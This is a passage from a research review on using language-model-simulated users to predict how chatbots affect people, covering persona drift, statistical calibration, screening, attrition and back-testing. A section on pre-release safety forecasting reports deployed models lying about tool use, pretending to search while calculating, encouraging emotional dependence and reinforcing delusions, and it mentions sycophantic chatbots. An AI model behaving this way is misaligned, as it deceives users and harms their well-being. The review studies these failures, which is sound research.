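The errors were largest for predictions of action. Among real participants, belief in climate change and willingness to work for trees correlated at 0.11. Among simulated participants, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt, 0.49 with the added examples and 0.75 with the reasoning prompt, even though the models predicted the outcomes in separate runs. The models seem to have predicted people's actions largely from the beliefs they would hold, although real people often hold a view without acting on it.

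To test this, Li and Ji rewrote three of the interventions and ran GPT-4o-mini again. When they reversed the argument of the scientific-consensus message, the model's overestimate of its effect on belief fell by 4.5 points, as it should if the model responds to the argument. The estimates for action did not follow this pattern, rising by 3.5 points when the researchers removed the persuasive content and falling by 1.3 points when they reversed it. Telling the model to treat attitudes and behaviour independently increased its errors for action with all three interventions. Telling it that behaviour usually changes less and more slowly than attitudes reduced the error for one intervention, barely changed it for another and increased it by 8 points for the third.

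A simulation of companion chatbots could fail in the same way. If it links feelings and behaviour too tightly, the simulated users will withdraw from their friends as soon as they find them less satisfying. People in the trial of sycophantic chatbots did not do this.

Li and Ji repeated part of the analysis on two more climate experiments, one with 5,948 people in 12 countries and the other with 14,837 people in 27. They formally replicated only the breakdown of how much variation in the errors came from the outcome, the prompt or the country. In all three experiments, this breakdown differed between errors in answers and errors in effects. In the largest, the type of outcome explained at least 93% of the variation in errors in answers but no more than 41% of the variation in errors in effects. In the 27-country experiment, country differences explained 4.9% of the variation in errors in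 answers and 53.9% of that in errors in effects. The main sources of variation changed between experiments, so the replications support the claim that the two kinds of error differ but don't give a general rule for where each comes from. The ratio of 2.10 and the result on prompts are based on one dataset.

The three models were small or old by 2026 standards, and nobody had fine-tuned them for this task. The three experiments were all about climate and did not measure long-term effects. A simulator has more ways to go wrong when an effect builds over months, but Li and Ji's data can't show how much larger the errors would be.

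### When the treatment changes who the user is

Errors can differ between conditions because the simulated people differ, even when they share a persona. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) argues that running one persona with two chatbots is closer to an observational study, in which people choose their own treatment, than to a perfect experiment with the same person in both conditions.

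A persona leaves most of a person unspecified, and a language model fills in the rest from everything in its input, including the treatment. Lin and colleagues give the example of a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. The model may write him as a serious athlete if the coach discusses training in technical terms, but as someone who rarely exercises if the coach speaks generally. When the two versions rate their coaches differently, the researcher can't tell whether the difference comes from the coaching or from the change in the simulated man.

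In symbols, let $a$ be the condition and $x$ the facts that the persona leaves open. A randomised trial and a simulation then average over different people:

$$\text{trial:}\quad \sum_x \mathrm{E}[Y \mid a, x]\,P(x)$$

$$\text{simulation:}\quad \sum_x \mathrm{E}[Y \mid a, x]\,P(x \mid a)$$

In the trial, $P(x)$ is the same in every condition, because someone's past can't depend on a treatment that chance assigns later. A simulated user's past can depend on the treatment, because the model writes the user's answers with the treatment in its input. The training text biases that past towards what is typical of people who choose the treatment, since it records a world where people selected their own treatments.

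Suppose the persona doesn't say whether the nurse has close friends. A nurse with friends would score 40 for loneliness and one without would score 60, whichever chatbot she used. If the model writes her as friendless in 60% of runs with a warm companion chatbot and 40% of runs with a plain one, the averages are

$$0.6 \times 60 + 0.4 \times 40 = 52 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.4 \times 60 + 0.6 \times 40 = 48$$

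The simulation reports that warmth raises loneliness by 4 points, when in this example the chatbot does nothing at all.

Lin and colleagues detect such drift with negative controls, which are questions whose answers the treatment should not affect. After each simulated conversation, they asked in separate branches about traits such as the user's race, citizenship and political party. They compared the conditions using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in how often each answer occurs. If 50% of users in one condition and 40% in the other say they belong to a party, the distance on that yes-or-no question is 0.1.

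Lin and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, GPT-OSS, Gemma and Gemini families, usually with 100 personas, each run 30 times per condition. The personas specified only age and sex. In one experiment, a leading statement preceded a political survey question. In two others, a chatbot spoke well or badly of a book or film over several turns, and the simulated user said how likely they were to read or watch it. The negative controls shifted substantially between conditions for most models, but barely changed for two of the smaller, older models in the film experiment. Lin and colleagues suspect that these two models are worse at inferring a person from context, in which case better models could drift more.

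Some of the measured distance is due to chance. Two sets of 30 answers to an evenly split yes-or-no question will differ by about 0.10 on average even if the users are identical. The figure rises to about 0.25 with five runs per persona, which is what the researchers could afford for Gemini 3 Flash. They acknowledge this bias, and they could measure it by running the same condition twice. Their stronger evidence is that the estimated treatment effects changed when they specified more about the user. This should have made little difference if the users had already been comparable.

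To specify the user more fully, the researchers ask each simulated person for further facts after the treatment, in both conditions. They pick one set of answers at random, add it to the persona for both conditions, and start again. They repeat this until the negative controls agree closely enough. In the political experiment, the distance eventually fell and the estimated effect stabilised. But adding region, income, education and marital status at first made the drift worse for several models, and questions tied to the particular treatment and outcome reduced it most. With GPT-OSS-20B, the adjustment did little in the book and film experiments.

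Even a successful adjustment only makes the two simulated groups comparable with each other. Lin and colleagues did not compare their estimates with human results, so an estimate that has stabilised could still be wrong.

Their conversations lasted only a few turns, so any conclusion about months of use is an inference. Suppose the nurse says in session three that she has nobody to call, and the model invented this detail to suit a warm chatbot. The memory record would then present it as fact in every later session, and the program may generate life events to match. By month three the two nurses could have different pasts, and the treatment effect would include all the consequences of that difference.

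Long runs also make the drift harder to detect. Over three months, a chatbot might really change how many friends someone has, so that number can no longer serve as a negative control. Facts from before the first session, such as how many siblings the nurse has or why she moved, can still serve as one. Writing more of these facts into the persona leaves fewer details for the model to generate, although the results with income and education suggest that the facts must be relevant to loneliness to help.

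### The same chatbots with simulated and real users

Few studies compare how changing a chatbot affects simulated users with how it affects people. Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did so in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, using 2,000 simulated conversations and 290 human participants. In some scenarios the user negotiated a salary and starting date with an AI hiring manager. In others the AI had a motive to hide something, for instance that a product it was selling didn't suit the buyer. The researchers varied the AI's warmth, expertise, adaptability and ability to infer the user's thoughts, and whether it showed users some of its reasoning. They also assigned the simulated users high or low extraversion and agreeableness.

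In the simulated hiring negotiations, the user's personality had the strongest influence and the AI's traits had little. With real people, the AI's traits mattered more than the user's personality, and showing the AI's reasoning made the most difference. In the sales scenario, showing the reasoning lowered a language model's scores for truthfulness, knowledge gained and financial benefit when the users were simulated, but raised them when the users were real. But the human participants' own ratings of the AI's truthfulness fell when its reasoning was visible, so even the human result depended on the measure.

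The comparison of personalities is weaker than the comparison of AI traits, because researchers can't assign personalities to real people, and 265 of the 290 participants counted as agreeable, which left little variation to detect. Cohen and colleagues also estimated the influences with an algorithm that gives no significance tests, and their simulated users all ran on GPT-4o, so the exact pattern is uncertain. Still, if simulated users exaggerate personality and react too weakly to the AI, that would be a serious problem for studying how chatbots affect people, because the persona would affect the outcome more than the chatbot would.

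### Resemblance and statistical correction

*This human study did not involve human subjects* uses the term "heuristic approach" for trusting a simulation because it matched people in a related setting. In statistical calibration, researchers instead collect human data in the setting they want to study and use them to correct the simulated estimate.

In the largest test of resemblance that the paper discusses, Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) simulated 156 published experiments in psychology and management. Depending on the model, their simulations reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Simulated respondents tend to vary too little, which makes even a small difference between averages look significant.

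Taken together, the two figures could mean that a significant simulated result is no evidence of a real effect. Suppose 30 of 100 possible chatbot effects are real. A simulation that flags 81% of the real effects and 83% of the others would flag about 24 real effects and 58 that aren't. About 30% of the flagged effects would then be real, the same share as in the original 100. This is a worst case, because the two maxima may belong to different models and a non-significant result in people doesn't prove that an effect is absent. The risk matters here because the month-long chatbot trials found several effects close to zero.

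Cui and colleagues' replication rate was lower for interactions, which are claims that an effect depends on something else (for example, that chatbots harm lonely people more than others). *The AI interviewer*, an article on interviews conducted by language models, reports an earlier count covering 154 experiments, in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of main effects and 47% of interactions. The success rate also fell from 77% to 42% on socially sensitive subjects such as race and gender.

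Raising accuracy does not remove the need for correction. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites a demonstration in which a model's predicted labels were 90% accurate, but an analysis based on them was biased by about 30%, and its nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. The errors varied with the thing under study, as in the tables at the start of this section. To substitute simulated people for real ones safely, a researcher would have to know that such errors don't distort her comparison, and she would then have little need for the simulation.

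Calibration measures the error instead. Applied to a treatment effect, one common method, prediction-powered inference, gives

$$\hat\tau = \hat\tau_{\text{human}} - \lambda\,\big(\hat\tau_{\text{sim, same people}} - \hat\tau_{\text{sim, large}}\big)$$

Suppose a trial of 200 people finds that a chatbot raises loneliness by 2 points. Simulated counterparts of the same 200 people show a rise of 5.5 points, and a simulation of 10,000 others from the same population shows 6. With $\lambda = 1$, the corrected estimate is $2 - (5.5 - 6) = 2.5$. The simulation exaggerates the effect in both groups, so subtracting one simulated result from the other largely cancels the exaggeration. The remaining difference suggests that the 200 people were slightly less susceptible than the population. The researcher chooses $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so $\lambda$ is near zero when the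 simulation is useless.

So far the gains have been modest. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was worth at most 1,275 extra human decisions. Two large social surveys gained up to 14%. By the usual formula for this method, a gain of 13% corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.35 between simulated and real answers. A longitudinal trial has a cheaper source of precision in each participant's own first score. If that correlates at 0.8 with the last one, adjusting for it is worth

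$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.8^2} \approx 2.8$$

times the sample. A simulation would have to add something beyond that.

Predictions can also help in designing such trials. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, call fully replacing human subjects unreliable. They work out when several of these combined estimators improve precision and provide software for dividing a budget between recruiting people and generating predictions.

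But calibration doesn't shorten the wait for long-term results, because the correction has to come from people measured on the same outcome after the same length of use. Data from week four can correct a simulation of week four, but the error may be different in month twelve.

### Ranking and screening interventions

The strongest argument for simulated experiments is that they could be useful without predicting the size of effects accurately. A company with forty possible chatbot designs can't run forty trials, but it could use a simulation that ranks the designs roughly correctly to choose which to test on people. It wouldn't matter if the simulation doubled every effect, because the ranking would stay the same.

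The strongest evidence for this use comes from Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues' *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (*Nature*, 2026). They assembled 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They used GPT-4 to simulate the respondents and calculated the predicted effects from the differences between conditions. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. A 2024 working paper on a slightly different set of experiments, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation stayed high for studies made public only after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just reproducing published results.

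Other studies have found similar results. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4's forecasts of the findings of a large experiment on emotions and gender. The forecasts correlated with the real effect sizes at 0.89, against 0.87 for 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters reproduced seven of nine laboratory experiments in operations management, while one with 7 billion failed on six. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) covers 276 field experiments, which are run outside the laboratory, and reports an accuracy of about 78%.

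These results are compatible with Li and Ji's. A model's correlation across hundreds of unrelated effects rises when it distinguishes strong treatments from weak ones, whereas Li and Ji measured how many points each estimate was off by. Li and Ji accept simulated effects as evidence for screening.

Choosing between chatbots is harder than predicting a mixed archive, because the candidates resemble one another. Suppose predictions equal the true effects plus random error, and correlate with them at 0.85 across the archive. If the true effects of similar chatbots are only a quarter as spread out and the errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to about 0.37. The *Nature* study includes data on a related case, 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments with many conditions. Correlations there were lower, but still comparable to those for experts' pooled predictions.

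Training a model on experiments may reduce the exaggeration. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a model fine-tuned partly on invented respondents whose answers match the published averages, spread and effects of real experiments. On studies held back from training, Chiron correctly predicted the direction of 90.5% of effects. Its average error in effect size was 0.22 standard deviations, while general-purpose models averaged errors of 1.25 to 3.90. Part of that difference may come from the spread of the answers. An effect of 2 points is 0.1 standard deviations if people's scores have a standard deviation of 20, but 0.4 if simulated scores have one of 5. The developers also ran the evaluation themselves, and the effect-size results come from only eight studies.

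Even Chiron's error would be large for chatbots. It exceeds the sycophantic chatbot's effect on satisfaction (0.20), so a prediction with that error could not reliably distinguish the effect from zero. Simulations are also most likely to get the direction wrong when effects are small. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites a set of 12 simulated causal effects in which 10 had the right sign, and the two with the wrong sign were among the smaller effects.

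If the company wants the most helpful design, a bad ranking wastes a trial or loses a good idea. But if it is trying to find out which designs harm people, a harmful design that the simulation ranks as safe may reach users without a human test. A simulated ranking is a reasonable way to decide which chatbots to test first, but not which ones to leave untested.

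## Production records: predicting what people do in live use

Surveys and trials cover people who have agreed to take part, often for pay. A company's logs record what customers did for their own reasons and with their own money or time, such as whether they bought something, stopped replying or came back the next day. Researchers have compared simulations with logs from a matchmaking service, a shopping platform and ChatGPT.

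### Simulated customers and real reluctance

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents seeking a partner for an adult child, and 793 of them paid. Chen cut off each buyer's conversation at the moment of payment so that nothing written afterwards could reveal the outcome.

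In a sample of these conversations, Chen picked three points, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the customer's messages. At each point, a language model received the parent's profile and the real conversation so far, and wrote the parent's next message. Another model call then placed the real and simulated messages on the same scale: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4). If the real parent wrote "busy" (0) and the simulated one asked about the price (3), the error was +3. Chen averaged the errors within each conversation and compared customers by what they eventually did:

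$$\Delta = \text{mean error for non-buyers} - \text{mean error for buyers}$$

With Claude playing the parents in 374 conversations, the mean error was +0.40 for non-buyers and +0.09 for buyers, so $\Delta$ was 0.30. Simulated non-buyers resisted in 13.5% of their messages, compared with 25.1% for real non-buyers, and weighed up the purchase in 40.1%, compared with 21.9%. The share of messages close to buying was 4.3% for both. The simulation therefore overstated non-buyers' interest without bringing them close to buying more often. With a DeepSeek model playing the parents, $\Delta$ was 0.33.

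The simulated parents were especially receptive to sales pitches. After the agent pitched the service, 75% of simulated messages considered the purchase, compared with 45% of real ones. After a neutral question, 4.7% of simulated messages and 3.5% of real ones did. A company that tested its sales agent on these simulated customers would overestimate how well pitching works.

Even a perfect simulator would have a positive $\Delta$, which Chen takes as evidence that a simulator can't portray the particular people who lose interest. This is because the simulator's predictions can't depend on who will later buy. Suppose 100 parents have had identical conversations so far. Fifty now resist (scored 0), of whom 10 later buy, and fifty consider the purchase (scored 3), of whom 40 later buy. A perfect simulator generates resistance half the time and consideration the other half, so its average score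 is 1.5 for everybody. The real average is 2.4 among the eventual buyers and 0.6 among the others. The simulator's error is therefore −0.9 for buyers and +0.9 for non-buyers, and $\Delta$ is 1.8.

Chen tried to correct the excess interest by telling Claude that parents may be uninterested, impatient or silent. This reduced the average error across all customers from +0.24 to −0.04, but $\Delta$ only fell from 0.30 to 0.29. Chen concludes that the instruction moved the error from non-buyers (now +0.10) to buyers (now −0.19). However, a well-calibrated simulator with no knowledge of the outcome would produce the same pattern, so the instruction may have helped more than Chen thinks. The overall error of +0.24 and the response to pitches are better evidence that Claude's simulated parents are too interested, since neither depends on who eventually bought. Chen reports the response to pitches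 only for the original prompt, and no human checked the model's labels.

Every test point in the comparison is a message that a real customer sent, so the comparison doesn't count departures, despite the paper's title. Chen measured the reluctance that often precedes leaving, but not whether a simulated customer would leave at the right time.

### Why simulated users stay

Many simulated users have no way to give up. Chen points out that the simulated customer in τ-bench, a widely used set of customer-service tasks, ends the conversation only when it has achieved the goal in its instructions. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 of these tasks. The AI agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. GPT-4o, playing the customer, was polite in 49%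 of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Simulators also often quietly changed approach where people complained.

Simulated feedback was also too favourable about the experience. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more humanlike than people did and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again, although it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. A program that used these ratings to decide whether simulated users return would keep too many of them. However, the people in this study were role-playing with goals set by the researchers, so their behaviour doesn't show when a customer with a real problem would have given up.

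Simulated users that can leave a conversation may still leave for the wrong reasons. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) tested a Qwen simulator that was supposed to work through a list of steps, and it failed in 137 of 500 conversations. A language model judged that almost all of the failed conversations had ended too early. Results also depend on which model simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), replacing one version of Claude Sonnet with another as the customer changed the same agent's success rate by nearly nine percentage points.

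### A cohort that loses 10% a month

If dissatisfied users never leave a simulation, its later sessions include people who would have quit by then in live use. Imagine a chatbot with 1,000 users, half of them satisfied (scoring 7 out of 10) and half dissatisfied (scoring 3 out of 10). Each user's satisfaction stays the same, and 10% of the remaining users leave at the end of each month. The table compares what happens when users leave at random with what happens when four of every five who leave are dissatisfied.

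| After month | Users remaining | Random: dissatisfied users | Random: average satisfaction | Selective: dissatisfied users | Selective: average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 5.0 | 500 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 900 | 450 | 5.0 | 420 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 729 | 365 | 5.0 | 283 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 531 | 266 | 5.0 | 125 | 6.1 |

A simulation without departures has all 1,000 users after six months, with an average satisfaction of 5.0. If real users leave at random, the simulation has too many users but the right average. If dissatisfied users leave first, the simulation has four times as many dissatisfied users as it should, and its average is 1.1 points too low. Deleting 10% of the simulated users at random each month would correct the number of users but leave the average at 5.0.

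The missing departures also distort estimates of harm. Suppose each month of use does the same small harm to a dissatisfied user and none to a satisfied one. The simulation includes 3,000 months of use by dissatisfied users over the half-year, whereas the selective cohort includes about 1,950. The simulation would overstate total harm by about 54%, even if its estimate of monthly harm were correct.

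The logs can also be misleading. In the selective cohort, average satisfaction among active users rises from 5.0 to 6.1 even though nobody became more satisfied. A company that looked only at current users might wrongly attribute the rise to its chatbot.

With a companion chatbot, selection might have the opposite effect. If lonely people stay while those who make friends leave, the remaining users will become lonelier on average, and a simulation in which no one leaves will understate their loneliness. The simulation therefore has to predict who leaves as well as how many. Survey attrition is a separate problem, since someone can ignore the second questionnaire and still use the chatbot every night.

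### The same shopper on later visits

Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *USERARENA*, compared simulated and real shoppers over repeated visits to a large Asian shopping platform. They linked 59,378 sessions from 5,768 people, who each made 4 to 15 visits. Gaps between visits ranged from minutes to more than 12 hours, and in 57.8% of cases the shopper returned to a product category from the previous visit.

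The researchers rebuilt the platform's pages so that a simulated shopper could scroll, open a product, add it to the basket, buy it or end the session. In one test, simulators received a real shopper's page and recent history and predicted the shopper's next action. In the other, they chose their own actions until the session ended, so an early mistake could change everything that followed.

The team's own simulator was a small Qwen model trained on records from other shoppers on the platform. During training, a second copy of the model was given a summary of a shopper's interests across all their visits, and the simulator learned to match that copy's predictions without the summary. On the linked visits, it predicted the shopper's next action correctly 30% of the time, in a score that excluded scrolling and weighted the other kinds of action equally. As in *PRISM-X*, groups were easier to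 predict than individuals, and the simulated sessions were much more realistic in aggregate. Their average length was within 0.72 actions of the real average of about eight, and they ended in purchases, full baskets or just browsing in almost the right proportions.

A simulator can match real users closely on one measure and still simulate them poorly. A/B Agent came closest to the real rate of adding products to the basket, even though the shopping site could not carry out 42% of the actions the simulator chose when running freely. It was also by far the worst at matching how real sessions ended.

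The platform had tested two product-ranking methods on real shoppers, so Zhao and colleagues could also check how well the simulators predicted a treatment effect. They ran each simulator with the same two methods, using 5,000 simulated shoppers for each, and compared the simulated change in clicks per page view with the real change.

| Simulator | Simulated effect as a share of the real one |
|---|---|
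| The team's trained simulator | 0.71 |
| Four other trained simulators | 0.02 to 0.30 |
| The same Qwen model without training | 0.004 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 1.58 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 2.15 |

All the simulators predicted the direction of the effect correctly, but most were far off on its size, and the large general-purpose models overestimated it. The comparison covers one pair of rankings and gives no confidence intervals, so the trained simulator's 0.71 may be partly due to chance. The comparison is still a rare test of a simulated effect against a live experiment, and it suggests that training on local records helps.

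The study doesn't measure whether or when a shopper will return. Everyone in the linked data returned at least three times, which excludes people who tried the site once and left. *LiveSim* (2026), a simulator of live-stream viewers built from seven months of logs, similarly leaves out users with no earlier history. Simulators built this way can learn little or nothing from the people who leave soonest.

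### OpenAI's forecasts of its models' conduct

Chen kept the real conversation and had a model write the customer's next message. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does the reverse, using real user messages and having an unreleased model write the next reply.

To forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave, the team took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2, after removing information that could identify users. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had GPT-5.4 write the reply. Another model then checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing facts or encouraging emotional dependence. The forecast was the share of replies that showed each kind of misbehaviour. After release, the team ran the same checks on about 700,000 real conversations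 with GPT-5.4.

The team compared the forecasts with two baselines. For the first, they assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model, as in the persistence baseline of a panel study. For the second, they used OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of difficult prompts that had provoked misbehaviour before. They converted the test results into expected rates using the relation between test results and actual rates in earlier models.

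Over three releases, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate of a kind of disallowed content would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The difficult prompts gave the correct direction in 7 of the 13. The simulation's predicted rates correlated with the observed rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this is less informative because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others and remain so from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for the assumption of no change.

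On the main test, which scored the forecast rates for GPT-5.4, the simulation did not beat that assumption. It was better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better on only 3 of the 9 kinds whose rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, and on 8 of the other 11. A forecaster can't use this difference to choose a method, since nobody knows beforehand which rates will change.

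| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

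The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, but the one for using the browser as a calculator was 21 times too low. The two kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to concerns about companion chatbots both became more common, and the simulation predicted neither increase.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on conversations that people had held with GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages matched real use, so any remaining difference had to come mainly from the testing environment, including how well it reproduced tools such as web search. Differences in the environment accounted for most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The team has since changed the software it suspects of causing the problem.

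The order of work is a good example for anyone testing simulated users. The team registered its forecasts and scoring rules on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It improved the method after release, registered new forecasts on 20 April and looked at the outcomes only the next day. The revised forecasts were therefore made without seeing the results, but not entirely before release. The team then found two mistakes in the baselines, both favouring the simulation, and published the scores before and after correcting them. Before the corrections, the simulation had appeared slightly better on average than assuming no change.

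OpenAI now uses the method in its safety reviews before releasing models. Outside researchers can try a weaker version with the public WildChat conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations.

Steinhardt wanted this kind of evidence from short simulations. Using real messages also avoids the problem in *PRISM-X*, where simulated users drew more flattery from chatbots than people did. But the forecast covers only a single reply, not what the user does next. If a new model encourages dependence, people may return more often and confide more, and conversations with the older model can't show that change. A rate per reply also doesn't give the number of people affected, since the same 32 replies in 100,000 could go to 32 different people or all to one person.

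### What logs leave out

Logs contain no direct measure of well-being. A user who writes every night for three months may be growing lonelier, or may be getting some help through a hard time. A simulation could predict the number of sessions perfectly and still be wrong about which is happening.

Logs also don't cover what people do outside the product. A log can show that someone stopped chatting at weekends, but not whether they spent the time with friends or alone. It can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, unless the company assigned access or different versions at random, as the shopping platform did with its rankings.

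Even a company's own records don't cover all use of its product. OpenAI's forecasts excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. If people choose Temporary Chat for their most private troubles, the remaining conversations will understate how common those troubles are.

A user's departure is easy to find in a log but hard to interpret. The nurse from the earlier example might stop using her companion chatbot because she has made friends, found it annoying, switched to a rival product or gone into hospital. The log ends the same way in each case, so a simulation could correctly predict the date of her last session and still be wrong about how the chatbot affected her.

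## How to run the back-test and read the result

No published study appears to have simulated months of AI use and scored the outcome against data from real people followed for as long. Seven searches of arXiv, a public archive of research papers, found none on 5 December 2026. The searches did not cover medical databases or news, and a company could have run such a test without publishing it.

Published papers already make claims that need this test. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, simulated users at four stages of development talking to six models over 12,960 simulated person-days. They report that short tests underestimate the risks to development, and that their own estimate settles only after 140 turns. But they compared the short tests with their longer simulation, and only data from a cohort of real young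 people could show which is closer to the truth. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) follows simulated students for 50 days under seven conditions, one of them without AI. After each exchange, a language model updates scores for stress, happiness, self-reliance, sociability and dependence on AI. The paper states that these scores don't measure effects on people, and it reports that a label shown to the scoring model influenced its scores.

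Two other papers cover part of the test. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) builds its personas from real users' chat logs and stages a mental health crisis after a stretch of everyday conversation. It evaluates the assistant's support, but not what later happened to the users. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*, compared long simulations with real behaviour, but only for daily activity without a chatbot. Simulators that drew on activity statistics came closest to the real mix of activities, but they broke routines into too many pieces and varied each person's behaviour too little.

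The most useful example of a back-test is *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026), which checks a simulator against 28 people in a trial that sent them suggestions to be active. The researchers ran the simulator 100 times for each person over weeks 2 to 12, starting from the person's real history and using the suggestions they had received. They then compared the real measurements with the middle 95% of the simulated ones. People's typical levels and broad patterns matched better than their changes from week to week. The researchers seem to have fitted the simulator, a statistical model, to the same 28 people, so this was an easier task than forecasting. But matching each simulation to a real person and comparing that person's data with the simulated range would work just as well for a chatbot.

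### Choosing a cohort whose results the simulator can't contain

Leakage occurs when information about the results reaches the prediction. Phang and colleagues published the results of the month-long ChatGPT trial in April 2025, along with the names of the questionnaires. A model trained on later text may have memorised the finding that the conditions barely differed. If that model plays the participants and predicts small differences, nobody can tell whether it simulated the trial or repeated the paper. *This human study did not involve human subjects* lists such memorisation among the main threats to validating simulations.

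A model can also learn the likely result from related studies. The follow-up results from the Character.AI cohort appeared no earlier than September 2026, so a model whose training data ended before then can't have learned them. But several of the same researchers had already published a study of AI companions and well-being, and a model could have learned what to expect from that. Correctly predicting the direction of an effect would therefore be weaker evidence than correctly predicting its size.

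A researcher can start checking for leakage by switching off web search and comparing the model's training cutoff with the date the results first appeared in a publication or the press. She can also ask the model what the study found. A correct answer proves leakage, but a wrong one doesn't rule it out, because the model may have learned a result that it can't state when asked. A stronger check is to score the simulation on outcomes that the cohort measured but nobody has published. If the simulation does well on the published outcomes and badly on comparable unpublished ones, leakage is the likely reason.

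The researcher can also leak the results into the simulator. If she knows that loneliness hardly changed, she may keep adjusting the prompt until simulated loneliness hardly changes either. Forecasting a wave that nobody has collected prevents both kinds of leakage, which is its main difference from testing on old data. However, she has to wait for the wave to be collected, and by then she may have replaced the simulator she was testing. Testing on old data takes only days, so it is good for finding gross errors and improving the simulator.

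A sealed wave, a round of answers that the cohort's team has collected but not released, is a reasonable compromise. Someone outside the simulation project holds the answers until the predictions have been submitted. OpenAI's revised forecasts for GPT-5.4 were close to this arrangement.

The cohort also needs records that show when people changed. Two surveys a year apart show only where people started and finished, and Zhang and colleagues recommend three or more waves or continuous logging. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people may use a chatbot differently when they know researchers are logging their conversations, so a simulation that matches a cohort of volunteers might still be wrong about people who aren't being observed.

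### Building the simulated cohort

Before generating any results, the researcher fixes the model that plays the users, the prompts, the way the program stores memories and the chatbot itself. She also fixes any model that scores transcripts, because a new one could create an apparent change where none occurred. Williams and colleagues fixed the instructions for their scoring model. Open models are easier to test because companies withdraw old models. The month-long trial of relationship-seeking chatbots used an open model, so another team with the steering vectors could run much the same chatbot years later.

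The personas may contain only what the cohort knew at the first wave. A person or language model that writes them by summarizing a whole record can easily include later information. For example, "a woman who became isolated after her divorce" reveals the outcome if the divorce happened in month five.

Each persona should include the person's first answers on the outcome, such as loneliness, because a simulation without them may start from the wrong level. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) tested whether models could reproduce how people changed their minds. None of the models reproduced people's starting opinions, and when the models weren't given those opinions, the simulated changes differed significantly from the human changes. When the researchers supplied the real starting opinions, the difference was no longer significant for some models.

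Each simulated user should fill in the questionnaire on the same dates as the real person did. The gap between the two Character.AI surveys averaged about a year, with a standard deviation of 88 days, so many people answered the second survey after about nine months and many others after about fifteen. If a chatbot's effect builds up over time, simulating exactly one year for everybody would give the wrong answer for both groups.

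The simulated sessions should also match the real ones in length and spacing. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, Replika users chatted on 6.6 days a week, as instructed, and few ordinary users are likely to be so regular. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that a long enough conversation in a model's input can by itself lead to delusional replies, so a simulation with twice the real amount of chat might test a chatbot that behaves worse than the one people used.

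People who stop must be counted the same way in the simulated and human data. Zhang and colleagues counted the 108 people who had stopped as having zero use at follow-up. With those people included, each additional standard deviation of use at follow-up was associated with well-being 0.08 standard deviations lower. Without them, the figure was 0.12. A simulation in which nobody can leave would have to be compared with the 0.12 figure, and only if its simulated users resembled the people who stayed.

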